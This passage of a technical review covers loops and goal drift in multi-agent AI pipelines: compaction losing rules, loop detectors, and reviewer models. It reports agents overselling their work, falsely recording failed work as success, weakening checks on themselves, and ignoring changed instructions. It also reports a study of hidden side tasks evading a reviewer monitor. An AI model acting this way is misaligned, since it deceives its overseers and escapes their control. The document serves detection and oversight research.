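| Anthropic's research system | Not reported | Developers watching simulations | Detailed assignments and limits on effort | Yes, if the harness includes its prompts |
| AI co-mathematician's review cycles | Not reported; tests had limits of 24 or 48 hours | Developers and early users | Escalation and time limits, which did not fully solve it | Partly; approval had to be unanimous, but the models also kept disagreeing |
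| Parallel researchers' narrowing ideas | 48 hours to seven days | Researchers who classified the ideas | Assigned directions, in one of two studies | Unclear; the agents shared a model, a forum and the same literature |

Fixing the behavior by changing the prompt doesn't show what caused it, because the new prompt could have supplied a missing instruction or suppressed a tendency of the model. To tell which, researchers would need to change one thing at a time and count the results. In Project Vend, they could run the same shop with Cash on a different model, then with the original model and a channel that closes at night, and compare how often the exalted conversations appear in each.

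## How summaries and shared notes carry a pattern forward

A loop or mistake can persist after a coordinator's context window is cleared, because later agents can still read text that a long run has left outside the window. Most of the evidence comes from single agents on benchmark tasks or in simulations, with a few observations from working systems.

### What survives compaction

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents research and programming tasks with time limits of 6 to 10 hours. When compaction started at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. According to *Slipstream* (2026), another study of compaction, agent systems now routinely compact well before the context window is full.

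The agent then typically resumes from the summary and a short run of recent messages, as in *CompactionRL* (2026). At the next compaction, it summarises the old summary together with what has happened since, a process that *RECAP* (2026) formalises. By the tenth compaction, the agent's account of the start of the run has passed through nine earlier summaries.

Other text survives outside the context window. A task list records decisions about what to do, usually without the reasons. Shared files hold finished work and notes that any agent with access can read. A memory store, a searchable collection of saved notes, can carry text into later runs.

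Agents can recover much of what a summary omits by rereading their files, but rules about how to work often exist only in the original instructions. One of Salle and colleagues' programming tasks had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the compaction prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often, so part of the rise may be because they wrote more of the later summaries. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so omissions from the summaries can't explain why they began.

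The researchers found a similar imbalance in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' requirements for features, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their limits on what to touch.

### From a guess to a fact

Suppose, for example, that a pipeline is moving a company's customer records to a new database.

1. A worker reports that the new database rejected 212 records, "probably duplicates". It has not opened any of them.
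2. The coordinator's window fills, and it writes a summary that includes "212 duplicates rejected".
3. The coordinator adds a line to the shared notes: "The new total is 212 lower because we removed duplicates."
4. Another worker counts the records, finds 212 missing, reads the note and reports that the total is correct.

The records actually belonged to customers with accented letters in their names, which the new database could not read. The shortfall should have exposed the mistake, but the second worker took it as confirmation. Restarting the coordinator would not help, because the note would still be there.

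The word "probably" disappeared in step 2. If each rewriting had a 30% chance of dropping it, it would have about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of surviving five rewritings. Once it is gone, an agent writing a later summary can't restore it without going back to the worker's report.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, looked for statements of this kind in 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while working on tasks in simulated apps. The model used the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, a popular agent system. About 18% of the entries had no source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary. The user's request did not count as a source, so an entry that only restated it could be unsupported. The unsupported share was 3% for exact details such as names and numbers, but 68% for items still to be done. Unsupported entries were correct about as often as supported ones (91% versus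 92%).

In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log had a yes-or-no answer for each habit, so the agent should have changed the meditation answer to "no". The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line in two of three runs. The third run succeeded with the same entry in its summary, so the entry made the error more likely but not certain.

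In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. No output supported 22 of those entries, and an output contradicted another three. Successful runs presumably followed their summaries too, so these counts don't prove that the entries caused the failures. Removing unsupported entries is a better test, and it raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts from 64.3% to 73.2%. Gains were smaller in three other combinations of model and benchmark.

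Only 20.5% of unsupported plans and decisions reappeared in the next summary, but the model wrote new ones each time, so every summary had about four. After three summaries, 5.3% of the original entries were still present. If every entry had a 20.5% chance of surviving each compaction, only about 0.9% (0.205³) would remain, so a few entries probably last much longer than the rest. A false statement is also likely to last longer once an agent has copied it into a file or acted on it.

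### Gemini playing Pokémon

A larger context window delays compaction, but it also keeps more of the agent's past behaviour in the context. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this problem in a harness that Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built to let Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*. The model first finished the game in 813 hours, while Zhang was still changing the harness, and then in 406.5 hours with the harness left unchanged.

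Gemini 2.5 Pro can read over a million tokens at once. But when the context of an agent using the model grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal and does not report how often it happened.

The agent chose its own goals and generally pursued them for as long as necessary. This helped it finish the game despite what the report calls "real and hallucinated setbacks". But the same persistence could keep an agent working towards a goal based on a false belief. In the second run, an instruction to act as a complete newcomer to the game seemed to reduce hallucinations, perhaps because the model relied less on what it remembered about Pokémon from training.

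Later models seem to cope better with long histories, although the evidence comes from other tasks. Salle and colleagues started compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and the choice made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's scores did not fall even after 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from about the eighth. These results are task scores, so they could miss some repetition.

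### Continuing another agent's trace

An agent may also inherit a history that it did not write. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulated hedge fund. The agent's instructions were to maximise profit and ignore carbon emissions, while messages from stakeholders pressed it to invest in greener companies. The researchers measured drift as

G = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

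where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the competing goal, and T is the total budget. When all the money is invested, S + M = T and the formula reduces to M/T, the share in the wrong stocks.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models had drift scores of essentially zero. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, one trace in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. In a second experiment, the goal was to reduce emissions for the first 16 or 32 steps and to maximise profit after that. GPT-4o-mini ran for the first phase and ten steps of the second, and then another model took over.

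The table shows which models consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over. "Thinking" marks versions that reason at length before acting.

| Model | After the 30-step trace | After a 16-step first phase | After a 32-step first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No |
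| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

In the 32-step version, most models recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones, even though their instructions explicitly covered existing holdings. In a similar run without a change of model, Qwen3-235B identified two holdings as "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. The models received the earlier portfolio as well as the earlier messages. Giving a new model only the portfolio would show how much each contributes.

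Some models also kept pursuing their own earlier goal after their instructions changed. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its standing instructions to minimising emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. The thinking version of Sonnet noticed and wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" Reasoning also protected models from being influenced by their own earlier errors, but it did not fully return Sonnet to its assigned goal after exposure to GPT-4o-mini's traces.

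Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first. When models took over a trace that included pressure to treat the sickest first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a portfolio.

The results provide little evidence about how often pipelines inherit drift. The 30-step experiment used a single drifted trace from an old, small model, and the models that took over all date from 2025. Those models also received the full trace, whereas an agent in a pipeline often receives only a summary or a set of files.

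### Compaction or a fresh start

When a context window fills, a harness can either compact the history or start a new agent with a written handover. Anthropic used both at different stages of developing its application-building harness.

| | Compaction | Reset with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves | The thread of the work, and often the latest messages | Whatever is in the handover and the files |
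| Loses | Details, reasons and some rules | Everything else, including repeated messages |
| Extra cost | Writing the summary | A more complex harness, more tokens and more delay |
| Can still pass on | Habits, plans and false statements | False statements in the handover or files |

The developers used resets to counter Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early, which they call "context anxiety". With Opus 4.5, they dropped the resets and let one session run throughout with automatic compaction. With Opus 4.6, the agent writing the code for a music program worked coherently for over two hours. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

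The duration and cost are measurements, but the preference for resets with Sonnet 4.5 is an engineer's judgement. Anthropic doesn't report how often each method succeeds on the same tasks. Cursor's use of fresh starts to counter drift is also based on its developers' experience.

Salle and colleagues measured several forms of compaction, and none consistently beat an ordinary summary. Saving the full history to a file the agent could consult did not help either. They did not test resets separately, but their ordinary method was close to a reset because it put the summary into an otherwise empty context window. The contents of the handover may therefore matter more than whether the agent counts as new. Agents also tend to overrate their own work, which is why Anthropic used a separate evaluator. An agent that writes its own handover could pass on its inflated assessment.

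A reset can help locate the source of a loop. If the loop returns when the new agent has the old files but not when it has a clean copy of the project, the old files are probably carrying it. If it returns in both cases, the cause is more likely to be the model, the prompt or the task.

### Whether drift levels off

If each turn adds a little drift and nothing removes it, an agent will move ever further from its instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles around a stable level, and they model it as

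D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

where D(t) is the amount of drift at turn t, g is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is bounded random noise, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. They measured D as the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on the goal. Zero means that the two sets of probabilities are identical.

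In one task, models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points over eight turns, while new requests pushed them towards a conversational style. In another, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Drift fluctuated in both tasks but did not keep growing. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered average drift by 6–12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

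To estimate where drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

The equilibrium is D* = −a/b, where the change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4. With reminders, it fell to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, the equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, contrary to the paper's claim that reminders consistently lower it.

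A negative b is weaker evidence of an equilibrium than it seems. Rearranging the fitted equation gives

D(t+1) − D* = (1 + b) × (D(t) − D*)

so drift approaches D* only if b is between −2 and 0. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Each deviation from D* would then be 1.44 times as large as the last and on the opposite side, so drift would swing away from the supposed equilibrium.

Values of b near −1 have a simpler explanation than a force that pulls the model back. If drift on each turn were an independent draw around a fixed average μ, the expected change would be μ − D(t), so a = μ and b = −1. Without reminders, b was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the fit can't distinguish such a force from ordinary variation around a constant level. Either would count against rapid growth, but eight turns are too few to reveal a slow increase.

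In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that every agent drifted more in simulations where it had spent longer on a temporary goal. Most models that Menon and colleagues tested also drifted more after 32 steps on such a goal than after 16.

These results are compatible with a slow approach to equilibrium. If the gap to the equilibrium shrank by 5% per step, drift would reach 56% of its final level after 16 steps and 81% after 32. Menon and colleagues' score also can't exceed 1, so it could not show unlimited growth. Runs of several hundred turns, with drift measured throughout, would be a better test.

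Even a stable level of drift may be too high for the task. In a long run, a reminder works only if the harness has kept the original instructions. If the harness takes the reminder from a summary that has lost two of three rules, the reminder will include only the third.

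## Detecting loops with counters and similarity measures

A reset or a new instruction can end a loop only if something detects the loop first. The simplest detectors are short pieces of code in the harness that count repeated actions or measure how similar recent messages are. Evidence about them comes mainly from the code and documentation of working tools, which give the detection rules but rarely their accuracy. The detectors' errors are known mostly from users' bug reports and from working through the rules by hand.

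### Counting identical actions

A counter needs a definition of "the same action". Detectors usually combine a tool's name and its inputs into a signature, and two calls match if their signatures are identical. Running the same test twice produces a match, while searching for "refund rounding" and then "refund rounding error" does not.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that is on by default. The detector searches everything since the last user message for five patterns, according to OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*.

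| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The same action with the same result | 4 times |
| The same action with an error | 3 times |
| Messages from the agent without user input or meaningful progress | 3 in a row |
| Two action-and-result pairs that alternate | 6 cycles |
| Repeated errors about the context window | Not stated |

The harness can then stop the run or try to correct it. The documentation doesn't define "cycle", so an alternating pattern may trigger the detector after either 6 or 12 actions.

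When OpenHands compares actions, it ignores details such as identifiers but includes the thought the agent wrote alongside the action. An agent that runs one command four times, with a differently worded reason each time, may therefore not trigger the first rule. In a pipeline, if the harness delivers assignments as user messages, each new assignment restarts the worker's count. Only a detector that monitors the coordinator could then catch five identical assignments.

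Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, combines three checks, which Google (2025) describes in comments in the code:

1. A counter stores the latest tool call and the number of times in a row that the agent has made it.
2. A text check cuts the model's output into chunks of equal length and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each one. When a hash recurs, the check compares the chunks themselves to rule out a coincidence. It reports a loop if one chunk has appeared a set number of times, with an average distance between copies of at most five chunk lengths.
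3. At intervals, a separate model judges whether the conversation is looping.

With chunks of 50 characters, for example, the copies could be at most 250 characters apart on average. The text check would catch a repeated sentence but miss a repeated 600-character paragraph. It also skips blocks of code, where repeated structures are common.

koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, part of another agent that copies Gemini CLI's approach, gives the threshold for tool calls as five in a row. The first detection sends the model a message telling it to take a step back, and only the second stops the run. The same file claims that two other coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have no loop detection and trust the model instead.

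Gemini CLI matters less than it did because Google announced in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* that it would stop serving free users and Pro and Ultra subscribers on June 18, 2026.

### Cycles that escape a counter

Gemini CLI's counter stores only the latest call, so an agent that alternates between two actions, A-B-A-B, restarts the count at every step. Catching this pattern requires a longer memory, but that is not always enough. The coding agent Crush has a rule, in *loop_detection.go*, that triggers when any call appears more than five times in the last ten steps. In ten steps of A-B-A-B, each call appears exactly five times, so the cycle can continue forever. The cycle A-A-B does trigger the rule, since A takes up at least six of the ten steps.

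Lowering the limit by one would catch the alternation. It would also flag an agent that runs the same test after every edit, at least while the test keeps giving the same result.

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, counts repeated calls separately for each tool. A call counts as a repeat only if the model makes it again after receiving the result, so five identical calls in one turn count as one. Calling a tool with different inputs resets its count, but calling other tools doesn't, so the counter catches an agent that alternates between two tools. It would miss an agent that uses one tool to alternate between reading two files, because the inputs change every time.

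### Repetition in changed wording

Signatures can't match two messages that mean the same thing in different words. Ko and Geiping used embeddings to compare where debates ended, and a harness can use them to compare messages as they arrive. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the embeddings of two messages. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

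Some tools compare each message only with the one before it. DeepEval's *Agent Loop Detection*, a score for evaluating agent traces, weights this comparison at 35%, identical tool calls at 40%, and steps that end up calling themselves at 25%. All three parts would miss two rephrased messages that alternate, if they differ enough from each other.

Suppose a coordinator keeps passing a timeout fault back and forth between two workers. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each message's embedding be a two-dimensional vector. The similarity of two messages is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

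| Turn | Coordinator's message | Direction of arrow | Similarity to previous turn | Similarity to two turns earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Database worker, please fix the timeout" | 10° | | |
| 2 | "This looks like a network fault, so the network worker should take it" | 80° | 0.34 | |
| 3 | "The network seems fine. Back to the database" | 25° | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 4 | "Queries are fast. Can the network worker look again?" | 68° | 0.73 | 0.98 |
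| 5 | "Let's give the database one more check" | 12° | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 6 | "Network worker, please re-examine the connection" | 85° | 0.29 | 0.96 |

With a threshold of 0.9, a test of adjacent turns never finds a match. A test at lag two, which compares each message with the one two turns earlier, finds a match at every turn from the third onwards. Real messages about the same fault would probably resemble each other more than these do, so developers need to choose the threshold by looking at productive runs.

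The recurrence at lag k measures this for any length of cycle:

R(k) = (number of turns t with cos(e(t), e(t−k)) ≥ θ) / (number of turns compared)

Here e(t) is the embedding of the message at turn t, and θ is the threshold. In the example, R(1) is 0 out of 5, R(2) is 4 out of 4, R(3) is 0 out of 3, and R(4) is 2 out of 2. R(4) is high because a two-step cycle also matches itself after four steps. A message that never changed would have a high R(1) as well as a high R(2). Wang and colleagues' paraphrase score is a lag-two measure of this kind, based on wording instead of meaning.

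Checking more lags finds longer cycles but produces more coincidental matches. If a productive message has a 1% chance of matching at any one lag, independently of the others, checking ten lags gives a 9.6% chance of at least one match. Requiring several matches in a row at the same lag makes these coincidences rarer, but it does not prevent false alarms from useful cycles, such as the rounds of drafting and criticism in Anthropic's design experiments, where every second message was a review. If the reviews resembled one another closely, a lag-two test would flag them even while the design was improving.

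### Compression and vocabulary

The compression ratio is the size of a text after compression divided by its original size. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy. If a message of 100 characters appears 20 times and each reference takes up 5 characters, the 2,000 characters shrink to 100 + 19 × 5 = 195, a ratio of about 0.10. If two such messages alternate over the same 20 turns, the compressed size is 200 + 18 × 5 = 290, a ratio of about 0.15. A detector that uses this ratio therefore doesn't need the cycle length as an input.

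Compression relies on exact wording, so it can miss loops in which a model rephrases itself. It also produces false alarms on useful but repetitive text, such as tables and test logs.

Vocabulary diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "Worker 3 has not replied" scores 5/5 = 1, and four copies of it score 5/20 = 0.25. Ordinary writing also scores lower as it gets longer, because common words recur, so the samples compared should be of equal length, such as the latest 500 words and an earlier 500. An agent working on a narrow technical problem may score low without being in a loop. A high score can be just as misleading, since the invented cosmic words that copies of Grok 4.1 Fast exchanged would have kept the score high even though the conversation was making no progress.

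None of these measures would reliably catch the pipeline that kept trying to fix a refund of $41.58. Its assignments moved from tests to documentation and then to other currencies, so their wording and meaning changed in every cycle while the wrong refund stayed the same.

### Checking for progress

A detector can look for a lack of progress instead of repetition. In Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that Microsoft released in 2024, the coordinator regularly answers a fixed set of questions called a progress ledger, including whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is moving forward. A counter records stalls, and when it passes a limit, the coordinator writes a new plan.

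The effect of such a counter depends on how far it drops when the run makes progress. Suppose the limit is three and a run repeatedly stalls for two cycles, then makes progress for one. If progress resets the counter to zero, the counter never exceeds two, and the run never triggers a new plan despite being stalled for two thirds of its cycles. If progress only subtracts one, the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and reaches the limit in the fifth cycle.

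The counter also depends on the coordinator's judgement. In the refund example, the coordinator would probably have reported progress after every "nearly fixed". If the harness had run the test and counted each failure as a stall, a limit of three would have forced a new plan after the third cycle. This method requires a result that software can measure. Even then, an agent looking for the cause of a difficult fault can take many useful steps before the number of failing tests changes.

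Checking for loops by comparing the results of repeated calls takes less computation. OpenClaw, the agent system whose compaction prompt Min and Chen studied, has separate detectors for repeated calls, alternating calls and polling that returns nothing new. OpenClaw's *Loop detection* explains that the comparison ignores details such as a job's running time and process number, which can change even when the job is stuck.

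OpenClaw also has a guard that ends the run if, just after compaction, the agent keeps making the same call with the same inputs and getting the same result. Such a loop may have persisted through the summary, so summarising again would probably not remove it.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a broader measure, the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve signs of drift into one number.

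| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency (C) | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use (T) | 0.25 | Choice of tools; order of calls; inputs |
| Coordination (I) | 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages needed per handover; how far agents keep to their own kinds of task |
| Behavioural boundaries (B) | 0.20 | Variation in length; new kinds of error; frequency of human intervention |

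Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. If C, T, I and B are the averages of the three measures in each group, the index is

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

Rath uses a workflow's first 20 interactions as the baseline and calculates the index over rolling windows of 50. The alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Averaging can hide a serious fault. If tool use became completely unstable (T = 0) while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not low enough for an alarm. Rath calls human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", but its weight is only 0.20/3, or about 0.07.

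The index also measures stability, and a loop can be very stable. A coordinator that sends the same plan every turn uses the same tools and writes messages of the same length. If the loop started after the 20-interaction baseline, the change in behaviour would lower the index at first, but a loop that started earlier would become part of the baseline.

Rath simulated 847 workflows and reports that those with a low index succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The simulation modelled the behaviour of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also supplied the correct answers. The paper's limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, but these too were simulated.

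The figures therefore illustrate what would happen if agents drifted in the way Rath assumed. They can't show how often real pipelines drift or whether 0.75 is a sensible threshold. Some of the measured harm also results from how the groups are defined. The index counts human interventions, so workflows with many interventions are more likely to be in the drifted group, where Rath finds 0.98 interventions per task rather than 0.31. Testing the index would require calculating it from traces of real pipelines and checking whether low values predict independently identified failures.

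### False alarms and delay

Loop detectors sometimes flag or stop work that is going well. LyalinDotCom reported in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* that Gemini CLI warned of a potential loop while a slow search of a large directory was still running. Cursor's detector cut off an internet address written in binary because it contained a long run of zeros, according to the forum thread *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*. The alarm in OpenHands' own demonstration is arguably false too, because the user asks the agent to run one command five times and the detector flags a loop after the fourth.

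A higher threshold reduces these errors but lets real loops run longer. CleverThis explains this trade-off in the code of a small detector, which reports a problem at the fourth identical call in a row, the fifth error in a row, or the sixth turn in a row without a tool call. The last rule could catch two agents that only praise each other, unless they send their messages through a tool.

A simple model shows how to choose a threshold. Suppose a productive agent follows any call with an identical one 20% of the time, for example to retry after a brief fault. If a single call counts as a streak of one, a streak reaches n calls with probability 0.2^(n−1). With a threshold of n, a run containing 500 streaks produces 500 × 0.2^(n−1) false alarms on average. Suppose the run also contains one real loop, which wastes n calls before the detector catches it. The last two columns add the calls lost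 to false alarms to these n wasted calls.

| Threshold n | False alarms per run | Total cost if a false alarm costs 10 calls | Total cost if a false alarm costs 1 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 203 | 23 |
| 4 | 4 | 44 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 13 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

The best threshold is seven when a false alarm wastes ten calls, as it might if the harness stopped the run. It falls to five when a false alarm wastes only one call, as an unnecessary reminder might. This is a good reason to warn the agent first and stop the run only if the repetition continues, as koda_core and OpenClaw do. But a warning helps little if the agent ignores it and the repeated messages stay in its context window.

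Checking at fixed intervals also involves a choice between fewer false alarms and faster detection. A proposed change to Gemini CLI, meant to reduce false alarms, would move the first check by a separate model from turn 30 to turn 40 and lengthen the usual gap between checks from 3 turns to 10. A loop that began just after a check could then run for ten turns before the next check.

The calculation assumes that repeats are independent accidents, so it fails for polling, where they are deliberate. Checking a two-hour job every minute would far exceed any threshold in the table. With its detector on, OpenClaw blocks repeated calls at 20 and has a general limit of 30, so a job that kept reporting "running" could trigger the block after 20 minutes. The detector is off by default because it might block legitimate calls, according to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*. By contrast, Alibaba's coding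 agent, Qwen Code, stops at five identical calls in a row even when its other loop checks are off, and its developers accept that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

A pipeline can avoid much of this problem by having the harness check the job and call the coordinator only when the job finishes, fails or exceeds a time limit. Repeated status checks by the coordinator would then be a much clearer sign of a loop.

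## Using reviewer models to detect drift

A reviewer model can detect patterns that a counter misses, such as five differently worded assignments that all follow from the same wrong diagnosis. Developers have used reviewers on working coding agents, but mostly to look for false claims, bypassed checks and unfinished features. The published accuracy figures below come from benchmarks and simulated tasks and don't measure how well a reviewer finds loops.

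### What the reviewer reads, and when

A review during the run can end a loop early, but each false alarm interrupts useful work. A review after the run interrupts nothing and can take the outcome into account, but it comes too late to help that run. Anthropic tried both in its application-building harness. With Claude Opus 4.5, the reviewer graded each stretch of coding. With Opus 4.6, which could do more without help, the reviewer graded only the finished build. This final review still found features that looked complete but didn't work, such as a record button in a music program that captured no sound. But a looping run may never produce a finished build, so a pipeline also needs reviews at intervals or whenever a counter raises an alarm.

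A reviewer that reads one step at a time will often miss a loop, because each step can look sensible. Reading the whole trace is harder. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used a model to review 8,600 coding sessions and found that omissions were harder to detect than active misbehaviour, because the reviewer had to check the entire session. A lack of progress is an omission of this kind. One compromise is to show the reviewer the last ten cycles in full, along with the user's request and a record of earlier test results.

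Without the original instructions, a reviewer can detect repetition but not drift. In some sessions Transluce studied, a coordinator was instructed to assign work and not to write code, but it wrote code anyway. One coordinator took over after a worker failed, then improperly recorded the work as a success. A reviewer that hadn't read the instructions might have seen only competent programming. The coordinator's current plan is a poor substitute for the instructions, because it may have drifted too.

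Giving the reviewer access to the agent's reasoning can also help it detect drift. For its June 2026 *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested whether agents could complete a harmful side task without a reviewer model detecting it. Mythos 5 succeeded in 14.4% of simulated runs when the reviewer was given only its visible output. It almost never succeeded when the reviewer was also given its reasoning, which nearly always mentioned the side task. A looping agent's reasoning may reveal less, because the agent usually isn't hiding anything, and may include a persuasive excuse for every repeat.

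Finally, the developer has to choose a reviewer model. A second copy of the worker's model is convenient but may make the same mistakes. A different model may avoid them, but if it is much weaker, it could still do worse than the copy. According to Anthropic, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on hidden side tasks, a medium-capability reviewer did much better than a weak one.

### A sample rubric for a degenerate loop

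A rubric is a set of written instructions for reaching a verdict. The untested example below borrows two features from Transluce's rubrics: the reviewer quotes its evidence word for word, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

1. Read the user's request and the last ten cycles. Write down what would count as progress on the request.
2. Quote at least three plans, assignments or actions from different cycles that try to do the same thing, and give their positions in the trace. Their wording may differ. If you can't find three, answer "no loop".
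3. Quote direct evidence of the state of the task before the first of these and after the last, such as a test result or the contents of a file. Don't rely on an agent's own claims of progress.
4. Search for progress between those two points, including any possible cause that the agents ruled out. Quote what you find.
5. Search for a harmless explanation, such as a job that is still running or a user who asked for the repetition. Quote the evidence for it.
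6. Answer "degenerate loop" only if the state has not improved and you found neither progress nor a harmless explanation. If you have no direct evidence of the state, answer "can't tell" and name a check that would settle the question.

In the refund example, the reviewer could quote "Fix the rounding error" from the first cycle and "Finish the rounding fix" from the next four, along with the result of $41.58 from the first and last cycles. It would still have to decide whether the new tests and documentation count as progress towards a release. Writing down a standard beforehand makes it harder for the reviewer to accept them just because they exist. A reviewer that saw only the coordinator's window would find "nearly fixed" in place of the later results and have to answer "can't tell", and the harness could then run the test.

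Transluce's rubrics tell the reviewer not to call a case severe unless the session contains strong evidence. This limits false alarms, but the reviewer could miss many loops in a pipeline whose reports leave out results.

Quotes are useful partly because software can check them. If the harness can't find a quote in the trace, the reviewer invented it. Selective quotation is hard for software to detect. A reviewer could quote two identical test results and leave out a better one between them, so the rubric also requires reviewers to search for progress.

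### How developers built their reviews

Transluce looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission. To write each rubric, the researchers gave Claude Fable an informal description of the behaviour, annotated examples and finished rubrics for other behaviours. They corrected Fable's draft by hand, ran it on 100 random sessions, read cases the reviewer had marked as severe, and revised the rubric. They also compared the reviewer's verdicts with their own labels for a small set of sessions.

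After several rounds of rubric revision, GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict, then decided whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. They chose Claude Opus 5 as the reviewer and also required it to mark a verdict as a "tough call" if repeated reviews would probably split about evenly.

The procedure concentrates on false alarms in severe cases, so it would reveal few of the sessions that the reviewer wrongly cleared. Transluce doesn't report the reviewer's accuracy or how much GPT-5.6 Sol improved it.

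Anthropic's review for the Mythos 5 system card looked for examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Claude screened 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model, using one prompt that described clear problems that seemed fixable and another that described mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic grouped the problems and published five of the groups as examples. The largest had 41 cases of guesses stated as facts, and another had 16 false reports that work was finished or tested. None of the five is about loops, but loops may have appeared among the problems Anthropic didn't publish.

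A broader review in the same card did find loops. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. They found cases in which Mythos 5 retried a failed action many times, or switched back and forth between interpretations before settling on one. Anthropic doesn't report how many such cases there were.

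The reviewer in Anthropic's application-building harness checked the product for faults and did not check the agents for loops. The developers added it because agents overrated their own work, but at first the reviewer was lenient too. It found real problems, then justified approving the work anyway. An engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that seemed wrong, and changed its prompt. Its grades became reasonable only after several rounds of these changes.

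One comparison suggests that the effort was worthwhile. A single agent built a video game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls, while the full harness built one with a playable game. The harness cost over 20 times as much and also included a planner, so the reviewer may not account for the whole improvement.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether models can find where a failed run went wrong. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the run succeed. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in 184 failed runs. The labelling took them about 84 hours, and they were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

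Some of the runs came from Microsoft's Magentic-One, and the rest from teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled. GPT-4o reviewed each log in one of three ways. It read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly picked which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, as a percentage, when it didn't have the right answer to the user's question, as in most live runs.

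| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
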